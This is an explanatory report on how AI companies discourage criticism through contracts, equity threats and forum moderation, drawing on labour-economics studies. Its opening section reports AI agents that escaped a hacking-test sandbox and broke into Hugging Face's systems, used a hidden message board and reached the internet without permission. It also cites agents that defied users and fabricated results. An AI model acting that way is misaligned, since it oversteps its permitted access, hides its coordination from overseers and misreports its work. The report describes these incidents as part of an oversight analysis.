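# How AI Companies Discourage Criticism, and Norms of Openness in AI Safety Communities

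## AI companies, their critics and the forums where they meet

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, and since about 2023 people inside and outside them have complained that the companies discourage criticism of their conduct. The complaints concern dismissals, legal demands, money, control over what researchers may publish, and contracts that forbid former employees to criticize the company. A company can answer that it has trade secrets to protect, and sometimes it will be right. Judging these disputes is awkward because most of the informed critics work at the companies, used to work there, test their models, or share funders and friends with people who do.

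### Two events of 2026

During an internal test of hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the isolated computers they were running on and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to, and OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were both "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model.

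The Hugging Face incident shows how outsiders can depend on AI companies for evidence about risky models. Hugging Face's staff caught the intrusion themselves and announced it on 16 July. Metz reported in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that they could tell an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out. OpenAI's investigators connected the intrusion to their own test on 20 July, and the company went public the next day. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodging journalists' questions at a round table while the company promised a technical report without giving a date. The report came out on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's first disclosure. With the report, OpenAI revealed that in late May one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching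 the internet without permission, which no outsider could have found out. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July had not realised that the board existed.

Five weeks is not in itself a sign of concealment, since OpenAI was still investigating. But everyone else, including Hugging Face, depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened on its machines. This was not an isolated case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the research nonprofit METR has documented 44 cases in which large developers' agents defied users' wishes, escaped from a test setting or fabricated results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, which they can currently do only with a company's permission.

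Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic, argued that the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the competitive pressure around it, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this class of technology. He did not call the work fake, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes. *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (Nairametrics, 2026) also quotes him suggesting "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He drew public attacks as well as support, some of it from current employees. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning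 superintelligence.

Researchers had left in protest before, and *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported a cluster of departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week that February. In September, more people spoke up while keeping their jobs. A New York Times report, republished by The Irish Times, names Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI who called for companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who wrote that he was worried AI would kill us all. The reporters also describe encrypted group chats between employees of different companies. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, "Jacob took the group chat public." The report also covers a new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold their employers to safety commitments.

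### The companies and the people inside them

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. People in the field call these the frontier companies, or just "the labs", because their models are among the most capable. Meta and Amazon also build large models but are less central to this report.

All three employ safety staff, whose job is to find out what the models might do wrong and prevent it. But not all inside critics belong to these teams. Coxon worked on making models more capable. Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google soon after him, worked on chips to make AI faster and cheaper. He left because he thought progress was already too fast.

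Accounts differ on how freely such people can talk. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, describes an elite group of researchers who have considerable freedom to discuss their work and their competitors in public, and enough bargaining power to push executives on safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, thinks current staff are discouraged from talking about the risk of human extinction, mostly by cultural pressure and sometimes by a lack of permission. He singles out Anthropic but cites no policy or document, and Hubinger's post is an obvious counterexample. Still, the two accounts can both be true, since a researcher whom any rival would hire tomorrow can speak frankly at less risk than a junior colleague.

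Another possible explanation for the quiet before September is that people worried about what their peers would think. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for AI regulation, told the New York Times reporters that people had been scared of seeming too alarmist or too extreme. If he is right, employers were responsible for only part of the silence.

### Evaluators, watchdogs and funders

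A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's models or safety practices. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies give METR free access to their models, but it takes no money from them and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies. Apollo Research does similar work, and Redwood Research, another safety research group, sometimes does too.

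An evaluator can also work inside the company. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises reading transcripts of the agents' actions. The results of such work reach people well outside the field. METR's president, Chris Painter, and Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, both testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI that autumn.

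Watchdog nonprofits are more distant from the companies. They read company documents and public filings, run campaigns, and occasionally go to court. The Midas Project monitors the conduct of AI companies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack.

Much of the money for this outside work comes from philanthropy. One of the largest funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Another is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought money to METR. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its employees have close personal ties to the organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. Staff who investigate grants must keep a list of relevant family members, romantic partners, close friends and former employers.

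### The forums

Much of the argument among these people takes place on three websites. LessWrong, a public discussion site that grew out of a community interested in clear reasoning, has become a main venue for debate about AI risk. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The AI Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018, is narrower and more technical. The LessWrong team runs it on the same database as LessWrong, so a post can appear on both sites. Writers often copy their posts to the EA Forum too.

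Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, but few people can post there directly. Its 2021 question-and-answer page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, puts the membership at roughly 50 to 100 people, who could publish without review and promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Members came from OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, universities and nonprofits, among other institutions. Representatives of major alignment research organisations also sat on the board that oversaw large decisions. These details may have changed since. It made sense for a research forum to have experts select good work, but this meant that employees of the companies under discussion helped decide what appeared in the field's most selective venue.

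One LessWrong thread illustrates the overlap. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was leaving the funder to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He mentioned that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, though he spoke only for himself. A reader asked how he could be comfortable accepting Anthropic shares when his work might require him to judge whether Claude was safe to deploy. An Anthropic employee replied that shares hardly affected their own decisions, and that social surroundings and a secure, high-status job probably biased them more. Another commenter objected that people do not notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith granted that the conflict was real, said he would take the shares for now, and promised to keep thinking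 about it.

Everyone involved deserves credit for holding this exchange in public, where an outsider got a direct answer from inside the company. The same closeness also has a drawback, because a person who posts harsh criticism on LessWrong knows that possible employers, grantmakers and collaborators are among the readers.

### What each critic knows and can lose

Employees know the most, because they see unpublished test results and hear the arguments over whether to release a model. They also have the most money at stake. One commenter under Carlsmith's post put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, and packages for a few of the most sought-after people in the industry have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Employees can also lose their jobs, as three did when OpenAI dismissed them, though the reasons for each dismissal have to be examined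 separately.

Evaluators learn about a company from what it agrees to show them, and they can lose that access. In a footnote to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, the investigators write that their work relies on good working relationships with companies. They were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders next time, and this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. This candid footnote is direct evidence that a company can influence what an evaluator writes without making any threat. Evaluators also face pressure from the labour market. METR's founder, Barnes, explains in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR has to compete with the companies for the same researchers at a time of "skyrocketing"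 pay.

A watchdog nonprofit usually has little secret information. It can lose donors, and a legal fight can take up its staff's time and make liability insurance expensive or hard to get, which may be enough to close an organisation of a few people. A forum writer with no institution behind them has the least information, mostly from public documents and friends, and risks their reputation and future job prospects. So, very roughly, the people who know most are those a company can hurt most, although a star researcher with offers elsewhere is less vulnerable than this suggests.

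### Legal and financial terms

A confidentiality agreement, or non-disclosure agreement (NDA), is a contract that forbids the signer from disclosing specified information. AI companies have an obvious reason to want NDAs, since a rival could copy a training method in weeks. Outside organisations accept similar duties in exchange for access. METR sorts what it knows into six levels, from public information to information that only certain people inside METR may see, according to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026).

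A non-disparagement clause goes further than a confidentiality agreement by forbidding negative statements about the company, even true ones based on public facts. For example, an engineer who has left an AI company and is bound only by a confidentiality agreement may not describe an unreleased model, but she may call the company careless and cite a newspaper article as evidence. A non-disparagement clause would prohibit that criticism too.

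Equity is a share in the ownership of a company, or a right to acquire one. It makes up a good part of employees' pay at AI companies. Employees normally earn it in stages, and the part they have already earned is called *vested*. On a four-year schedule with equal steps, someone who leaves after two years keeps half and forfeits the rest. Vested equity is therefore pay for work already done, but it may be hard to sell. Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its employees can usually sell only when the company arranges or permits a sale. An employer that could cancel a former employee's vested equity, or exclude them from a sale, would have leverage over them long after they left.

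A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or to testify, and a court can punish someone who ignores it. Government investigators issue subpoenas, as when California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Parties to a private lawsuit can also issue them, including to people outside the case. A large company's lawyers handle subpoenas routinely, but a small nonprofit may have to hire a lawyer and search years of messages.

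A whistleblower is a person, usually an insider, who reports wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, the employer or the public. The law protects some of these reports, known as protected disclosures, from contract terms and from retaliation, which is punishment for raising a concern. Protection depends on what the person reports and to whom. Coxon's posts, as the press reported them, accused two companies of recklessness but did not allege that either had broken a law, so it is far from clear that a whistleblower statute would cover posts like his.

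## What counts as suppressing criticism

Few people admit to suppressing criticism. A company whose lawyers write to a former employee will usually say it is protecting confidential information. A commenter whose post is removed for insults may complain of censorship. A useful definition has to classify such cases without relying on either side's description.

Suppressing criticism means using power over a speaker or platform, rather than argument, to remove, punish or deter criticism. The power may come from an employment contract, a grant, a large legal budget or ownership of a website, and the actor may use it to dismiss someone, threaten to sue or delete a post. The action must also be a response to a critical statement or an attempt to prevent one. If a company fires an engineer for stealing hardware, the dismissal is not suppression even if the engineer had posted criticism of the company,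 although such posts are a good reason to check that the theft happened.

*Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (Clark, Jussim and colleagues, 2023), the nearest scholarly account, defines scientific censorship as action aimed at keeping particular ideas from an audience for reasons other than low scientific quality. In hard censorship, an authority such as a journal or university uses its power to stop an idea from spreading. Soft censorship uses social punishment or the threat of it, including ostracism and double standards in hiring. Soft censorship is broader than suppression, since colleagues with no power over a scientist's job or platform can still shun her. The distinction is useful for AI companies because a company can answer for what its managers do but hardly for whom its engineers avoid socially.

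### Intent and effect

The phrase "aimed at" makes intent part of Clark and colleagues' definition. Intent is hard to establish, because outsiders cannot see it and people who mean to suppress criticism seldom say so. But a definition based only on effect would cover far too much. It would include closing an office to save money, if that silenced any critics who worked there, and publishing a good rebuttal that persuades a critic to stop writing.

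One workable position is that suppression must be motivated by the critical content, but not necessarily by malice. Clark and colleagues list benevolent motives for censorship, such as protecting a scholar from the consequences of publishing, alongside selfish and punitive ones. The later *Reply to Darlow and Gray* (Clark, al-Gharbi and colleagues, 2024) cites the economist Roland Fryer, whose colleagues told him privately not to publish his findings on police shootings because they would ruin his career. Such a warning is advice when it comes from a friend, but even a kind warning would count as suppression if it came from a department head who decides on promotions, because the scholar would risk a promotion by publishing.

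To judge whether an actor responded to a statement because of its content, one can ask whether the actor would have treated an equally rude and equally revealing statement the same way if it had praised the company. A single case rarely settles this, but several cases may. Clark and colleagues describe an experiment by Ceci and others, who found that ethics boards were more likely to reject proposals to study discrimination against white men than otherwise identical proposals about women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as small samples, but applied them inconsistently, which nobody could have detected from one rejection letter. The same ambiguity leads some authors to believe that a journal censored them when their work deserved rejection.

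Broad rules that nobody wrote with critics in mind are still hard to classify. Suppose a start-up's lawyer copies a standard confidentiality agreement, and its vague wording frightens an employee out of making a lawful complaint. This is a *chilling effect*, in which someone withholds lawful speech for fear of a penalty, whether or not the penalty ever comes. Under this report's definition, it becomes suppression only once the company knows that the wording deters lawful criticism, could easily narrow it, and keeps it anyway. Reasonable people could draw this line elsewhere.

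Whether an act counts as suppression is a separate question from whether it is justified. Darlow and Gray, replying to the 2023 article, argued that censorship can be warranted to prevent harm. Clark and colleagues answered that nobody has the data on harms and benefits to support such a judgement. The two sides could disagree about this while agreeing on which acts were censorship, and the same distinction is useful when assessing companies.

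### Neighbouring practices

A company that forbids staff to publish a training method, whatever their opinion of the company, is restricting information rather than suppressing criticism. But confidentiality terms often cover much more than trade secrets. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes an employment contract from the Weinstein Company, the film producer, which treated as confidential any non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company and its executives. Wording that broad covers misconduct as well as business plans. The paper also quotes an employment attorney who advises firms worried about online reviews to have every new employee sign a non-disclosure agreement. If someone later posts a bad review, the attorney says, a strong letter about confidentiality may get it taken down.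 Sending such a letter counts as suppressing criticism because the firm has power and is using it to remove a criticism without disputing its content.

Forum moderators also use power rather than argument, but removing insults or spam does not suppress criticism as long as they remove the same things from posts that praise the company. If they enforce the rule on tone only against critics, they are using it as a pretext for suppressing criticism.

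A company that rebuts a critic is making an argument, even when the rebuttal is harsh and the company has a far larger audience. A request for correction is similar if the company identifies a sentence, gives a reason to think it false and leaves the writer free to refuse. When the same request comes from a law firm and mentions damages, a blogger without a lawyer is less free to refuse. The company may still be right about the sentence, but the blogger may give way for fear of having to pay damages.

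Asking a critic to withhold dangerous technical information, such as a working method for breaking into a power grid, may not count as suppression. Clark and colleagues are wary of editors who reject papers over possible, unspecified harms, but they allow that it may be reasonable to weigh harm before publication when it is extreme, tangible and demonstrable, as with research that raises the risk of a pandemic. Applied to AI, this standard suggests that a company can ask a critic to leave out the exact steps that make a model ignore its safety rules, but has no such ground for objecting when the critic says that the steps exist and work.

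### Three hard cases

Suppose a company asks a forum to delete a post that accuses it of rushing out a model and includes a leaked description of how it trained the model. The obvious answer is to cut the description, leave the accusation and note the cut. If that satisfies the company, it was protecting a secret, but if it still wants the whole post deleted, the secret looks like a pretext for removing the criticism.

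The case is harder when the secret is also the evidence. If the leaked passage is an internal test result that shows the model failing a safety check, removing it would leave an accusation that the company could dismiss as unsupported. The decision should depend partly on what a rival could do with the information. A rival could copy a training method, but a failed test is mostly of interest to customers and regulators, and being embarrassing doesn't make it a trade secret. The forum might publish the result in general terms and withhold whatever would help a competitor. It also matters whether the moderators can refuse the company's request without consequence. A company that hints at a lawsuit, or pays part of the forum's costs, is using power rather than just asking.

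An employer that asks staff to clear public posts with its press office has power over everything they post, but the rule applies to praise and criticism alike. Companies have ordinary reasons for such rules, since reporters may mistake an engineer's guess for a company announcement. Whether the rule suppresses criticism depends on how the press office applies it. An office that approves positive posts within an hour but delays posts that raise concerns for three weeks is suppressing criticism, even if it never rejects a post.

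Outsiders do not see the refusals or delays, so they have to judge by who speaks. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, points to interviews, released by the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research in autumn 2026, in which lab employees gave their personal views on extinction risk. He writes that such interviews tend to come from former employees, which fits his view that the companies discourage current employees from speaking. A restrictive press office would produce this pattern, but the pattern alone proves little, because people who worry most are also more likely to leave, and people who have left have more time for interviews.

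The third case happened on LessWrong in July 2010. A user called Roko argued that a powerful future AI might have reason to torture people who had imagined it but had not helped create it. If the argument worked, reading it would put a person at risk, so it became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the site's founder, called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the topic for several years.

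Yudkowsky's deletion of Roko's post appears to meet every part of the definition. He controlled the platform, and deleting a post is not a way of arguing against it. The post was also a criticism, which people who retell the story often miss. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko used Yudkowsky's own decision theory to argue against his informal account of the goals an ideal AI should have, and concluded that nobody should build such an AI.

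Yudkowsky's stated reason for the deletion, however, was harm. In his comment at the time, he mentioned nightmares and the danger of giving a future AI a motive for blackmail. Years later he wrote that he had never thought Roko's argument was correct, but had feared that a repaired version might be dangerous and had seen no benefit to anyone in reading it. He would probably have deleted an equally alarming post that was favorable to his theory, so the deletion was probably not aimed at criticism. It was censorship on grounds of harm, and those grounds were weak, since the harm was speculative and commenters on the site broadly rejected the argument.

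The ban on the topic that followed is harder to excuse. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, it gave LessWrong users little opportunity to explain what they believed, and outsiders pieced the story together from rumours and fragments of old threads. The ban also made it hard to argue on the site that the deletion had been a mistake. Although it did not begin as a way to suppress criticism, it came to protect a moderator's decision from criticism, apparently unintentionally.

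### How an unused threat can silence people

A simple model shows how fear of a penalty works. Let *B* be the benefit a person expects from speaking, including whatever satisfaction there is in having warned others. Let *p* be the probability of a penalty and *L* its size, and let *S* be the social cost, such as lost friendships. The person speaks when

*B* > *p* × *L* + *S*.

The figures in the table are all invented. They describe an engineer who has left an AI company and wants to criticise it in public. She would pay up to $8,000 to do so, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that the company will punish her.

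| | Large penalty | Small penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of speaking (*B*) | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Size of penalty (*L*) | $1,000,000 | $50,000 |
| Probability of penalty (*p*) | 1% | 1% |
| Expected penalty (*p* × *L*) | $10,000 | $500 |
| Social cost (*S*) | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total expected cost | $11,000 | $1,500 |
| Result | Stays silent | Speaks |

With a million dollars at stake, any probability of losing it above 0.7% is enough to keep her quiet, because ($8,000 − $1,000) ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.007. With $50,000 at stake, the probability would have to exceed 14%. If 200 people leave the company in her position, each with a million dollars at risk, all 200 stay silent and the company never has to punish anyone. It can then truthfully say that it has never enforced the term, but this is no evidence that the term had no effect. For the same reason, OpenAI's threat to departing employees'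 vested equity mattered even if nobody lost any equity.

The model probably underestimates how many people stay silent. It treats a 1% chance of losing a million dollars as equivalent to a certain loss of $10,000, but someone whose savings are mostly in company shares would pay much more than that to avoid the gamble. A warning also mainly benefits other people, while the speaker bears the risk alone. Anonymity lowers *p*, but it also lowers *B*, because readers have less reason to believe a critic whose job they cannot check.

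The model uses the speaker's own estimate of the probability, and employees are often wrong about the law. The best evidence comes from noncompete clauses, which forbid a departing employee to join a competitor and which some American states do not enforce. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020), in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, used nationally representative data on 11,500 people and found that those with noncompetes changed jobs less, and moved less to competitors, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found a likely reason, which is that many employees believe unenforceable noncompetes are enforceable. About 70% believed this in states that do not enforce them, compared with about 75% in states that do, according to a review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss scholarship.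 When Prescott and Starr told employees the truth, the employees changed their beliefs and plans, but an unenforceable clause still affected their decisions about new jobs.

People also have to notice a clause before it can deter them. *Clause and Effect*, by Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, randomly varied the terms of about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters in a field experiment with two finance firms. Removing the noncompete raised movement between the competing firms by 36–52%, yet many workers seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended. So reminding departing employees of a clause may deter them more than having them sign it. The experiment also bears on the companies' usual defence, that they are protecting secrets. Every contract kept its non-disclosure agreement, and removing the noncompete led to no detectable leakage. In that setting, firms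 could drop a broad restriction and protect their secrets with a narrower one. These results may not carry over to AI companies, because criticising an employer is different from leaving for a rival, and a frontier model's training method is worth more than a recruiter's client list.

Academic surveys also fit the model. Clark and colleagues cite a national survey of US faculty in which 4–11% said they had been disciplined or threatened with discipline for teaching or research, while 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. More faculty hold back than have been sanctioned, although some may do so out of tact.

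### What happened when three states narrowed confidentiality agreements

Comparing the same workplaces with and without a contract would help measure how much criticism it prevents. Three American states made a similar comparison possible when they restricted such contracts after the #MeToo movement drew attention to agreements that hid sexual harassment. California's law took effect in January 2019, New Jersey's in March 2019 and Illinois's in January 2020. All three barred employers from using contracts to conceal certain kinds of unlawful conduct, without changing protection for trade secrets. California's law was the broadest. It explicitly named non-disparagement agreements, covered all unlawful acts in the workplace and applied to contracts employees had already signed.

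Sockin and colleagues studied what employees then wrote on Glassdoor, a website where people anonymously review their employers and rate them from one to five stars. Their main estimate rests on about 3.65 million reviews from January 2015 to June 2021. The states, including California, passed other measures against harassment at the same time, which would distort a simple before-and-after comparison, so the economists also compared industries within each state. If non-disclosure agreements had been suppressing criticism, reviews should have worsened most in the industries where the agreements were most common. In a 2017 survey by the pay-data company Payscale, 41% of construction workers had signed one, against 65% in the information industry and 70% in professional, scientific and technical services. The economists measured how the gap in reviews between industries with more and fewer agreements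 changed, then subtracted the change in the same gap in states without such laws to remove national trends.

Ratings fell by 0.27 stars for a move from zero to full coverage. About 60% of workers in an average industry had signed an agreement, so the average effect was 0.27 × 0.6, or about 0.16 stars, which is 4.7% of the mean rating of 3.48. One-star reviews became 16% more likely and five-star reviews 14.5% less likely. Reviewers wrote about 8% more in the section on a job's drawbacks, but no more in the section on its good points. Mentions of harassment and related behaviour rose by 22%, from a base of about 2% of reviews.

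Among reviewers who left one to three stars, the share who hid their job title fell by 23%, which counts against the explanation that workplaces simply got worse. People with bad things to report normally hide more about themselves, so the fall suggests that they had become less afraid. Glassdoor changed its form around the time of California's law in a way that reduced concealment, but it did so in all states, so the comparison should account for the change. Publicity accounted for part of both effects. When the economists controlled for news coverage of non-disclosure agreements, the effect on ratings shrank by a fifth and the effect on concealment by about a quarter.

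A later version, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), reports slightly larger effects. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that ratings fell by about 6%, with the drop concentrated among employers that already had low ratings, and that mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The old agreements had therefore helped the reputations of bad employers most. Better employers lost out because applicants could not easily tell them apart from the rest.

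Other researchers have found similar effects outside review sites. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) reports that safety inspections prompted by whistleblowers rose significantly in states that restricted these agreements. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) reports that press coverage of affected companies increased and grew more negative, mainly for companies with large workforces and high media visibility. The leading AI companies are visible, but some employ far fewer people than the corporations in such samples.

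This is good evidence that broad agreements keep true and useful criticism from the public in ordinary American workplaces, but it does not measure the effect at AI companies. The laws concerned unlawful conduct, whereas much criticism of AI companies is about lawful decisions, such as releasing a model too soon. Glassdoor reviewers are already protected by anonymity, and few of them stood to lose very valuable shares. A safety researcher who criticises an employer under their own name risks much more, so a contract could affect them more. But the effect could be smaller if the researcher is well known and has other job offers.

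### When suppression backfires

Some attempts at suppression draw attention to the thing they were meant to hide. People call this the Streisand effect, after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to restrict pictures of her home on a public website attracted many more viewers. An 1877 notice, *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, records that after prosecutors in England took action against a book, its sales rose from 500 copies to 125,000. LessWrong's ban on the basilisk also drew attention to it. The website RationalWiki became the main source on the affair for several years, and Slate ran an article on it in 2014.

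If this happened reliably, suppression would defeat itself and there would be little need to worry about it. *Book Bans in American Libraries* (Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues, 2025) compares library circulation of the 25 titles that US school districts and libraries banned most often with that of similar books that nobody had banned. Because bans came at different times in different states, the study could separate their effect from general changes in reading. Circulation of the banned titles rose by 12%, and by 11.2% even in states without bans. The whole increase came from books by lesser-known authors, and books that attracted a lot of attention on Twitter gained more.

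But these were the most famous bans. *Book bans in political context* (Goncalves, Langrock and colleagues, 2024) looked at all 2,532 bans that the free-expression group PEN America had recorded for the 2021–22 school year, and found that interest in the books was largely unaffected at state and national level. The bans covered 1,643 titles, and the researchers measured interest by Google searches and book sales (Langrock and Spoon, *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children's Literature Featuring Diverse Characters*). Spoon told the University of Colorado Boulder that she doubted many people knew about the bans. The two studies use different measures, but their findings are compatible, because bans that become news can increase readership and most bans do not become news.

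Something similar seems to hold for censorship in general. *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, an overview on the EA Forum, concludes that a large backfire usually requires organised opponents who know how to use the media. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, report that when a government suddenly blocks something people are used to reading, many of them learn to get around the block and then reach material that the government had censored for years.

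This suggests that an AI company takes a risk when it deletes a popular post or sues a well-known critic, since the audience already exists and will notice. A contract that an employee signs on the first day is far less risky because it prevents the criticism from being written, so readers don't notice its absence. The size of either effect can't be estimated from the book studies, because the banned books remained on sale and in other libraries, whereas an unpublished safety result may exist only on a company's own computers.

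### The cases nobody hears about

When a company suppresses a criticism completely, the public sees neither the criticism nor any sign that it was suppressed. Jansen and Martin's *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* lists hiding the existence of censorship first among the tactics censors use to reduce outrage. A self-concealing clause hides censorship by contract, because it forbids the signer to reveal that the clause exists. The known cases are therefore a biased sample, made up largely of failed attempts.

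The cases that become public can be a misleading sample. Suppose, for illustration, that companies make 100 attempts to silence someone. Ninety succeed and stay hidden, and ten become public, of which eight cause a scandal that spreads the criticism. An observer who knows only of the ten will conclude that suppression backfires 80% of the time, when the true figure is 8%, and will underestimate the number of attempts by a factor of ten.

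The sample also over-represents critics who had savings, a lawyer or a press contact, and companies that put their threats in writing. It includes mistaken accusations too, because someone who lost a job for poor work may sincerely believe that criticism was the reason, and the employer may be unable to discuss the personnel file. Assuming that every public accusation is true therefore doesn't correct for the hidden cases.

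This makes comparisons between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind especially unreliable. A company with many known cases may have suppressed more criticism, or it may have had more employees who were willing to talk. Evidence that does not depend on a critic coming forward is better. The text of a standard contract shows what a company threatened to do to everyone who signed it, including those who never complained. A change in the law can lead people to say what they had been withholding, as it did on Glassdoor. A press office could also publish how many posts it refused or delayed, and why, so that outsiders could check whether it treats criticism and praise alike.

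## Contract terms that forbid criticism

Contracts are the easiest place to check how AI companies treat critics, because a term forbidding criticism is either in the contract or not. Between May 2024 and November 2026, former employees and journalists revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each asked at least some staff to promise not to criticise the company. All three backed down after the promises became public, though to different degrees.

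### One sentence and three kinds of term

Suppose a former employee wants to post, "The company published its safety report three weeks after it released the model, and that was irresponsible." Both dates are public, so a confidentiality agreement would allow the post, but a non-disparagement clause would forbid it. A self-concealing clause would instead forbid her from explaining her silence by saying, "I can't comment, because I promised not to criticise the company."

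A company that combines the last two terms also misleads people who never signed anything. Outsiders tend to take it as a good sign when former staff don't criticize a company. If some of them may have secretly promised not to, outsiders can learn very little from the silence of any former staff, including those who signed nothing.

Commenters on Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), a LessWrong post about the first of the three cases, discussed a partial remedy. A person posts a dated statement that they have not signed any agreement they are forbidden to mention, and takes it down if they sign one. The idea comes from the "warrant canary", which an internet company uses to hint that it has received a secret government order. The comparison is imperfect because warrant canaries rely on American protections against a government forcing people to speak, and a private company could argue that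 taking the statement down is a breach of contract.

### OpenAI, May 2024

On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and never to acknowledge the promise. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, according to the passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Five days later, Piper published the documents behind the story in a second Vox article, reposted on the site North County Cruisers.

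According to *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a post on the EA Forum, employees' original contracts said that anyone who declined to sign a "general release" on leaving would give up even vested equity. A release is ordinarily a promise not to sue, but employees learned only when they left that OpenAI's version included a lifetime ban on criticism. In exchange, OpenAI offered them only the equity they had already earned.

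The separation letter gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep their shares, but in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, an OpenAI representative repeated the seven-day limit. Another employee, who wanted two more weeks, received an email warning that not signing could affect their equity. According to Mowshowitz, the company always extended the deadline when someone held out, but employees who gave in before the deadline would not have known that.

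One former employee refused to sign the first version and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then dropped the threat to cancel his equity but warned him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers (share sales that a private company arranges). He would still own his shares but might be unable to sell them for years. The founding documents of the company that holds OpenAI's equity also allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and to decide who could sell.

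*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* describes people who signed the agreements as personally liable, without limit and for life, for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation. The post dates the agreements to at least 2017, whereas OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, dated the equity provision to 2019. Both dates may be right, because OpenAI had no equity to threaten until it created a for-profit arm in 2019.

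Daniel Kokotajlo did the most to expose the terms. He left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and he refused to sign. *OpenAI Exodus*, written before the company backed down, put the equity he was giving up at 85% of his family's net worth. He was still under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, so he could say why he had left but not what he had worked on. OpenAI later said that it had never taken vested equity from anyone, including people who did not sign, which would mean that Kokotajlo lost nothing. When he made his decision, however, the documents said that he would lose his equity.

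Piper wrote that most former employees gave in and signed. Mowshowitz writes that everyone before Kokotajlo did, but this is probably an exaggeration, since *Articles about recent OpenAI departures* quotes Cullen O'Keefe, another former employee, as saying he has no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI. Still, the terms stayed out of the press for years. Whistleblower Network News reports that anonymous sources told Vox few people were willing to discuss the company publicly, partly because of the exit agreements.

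#### What the executives said and signed

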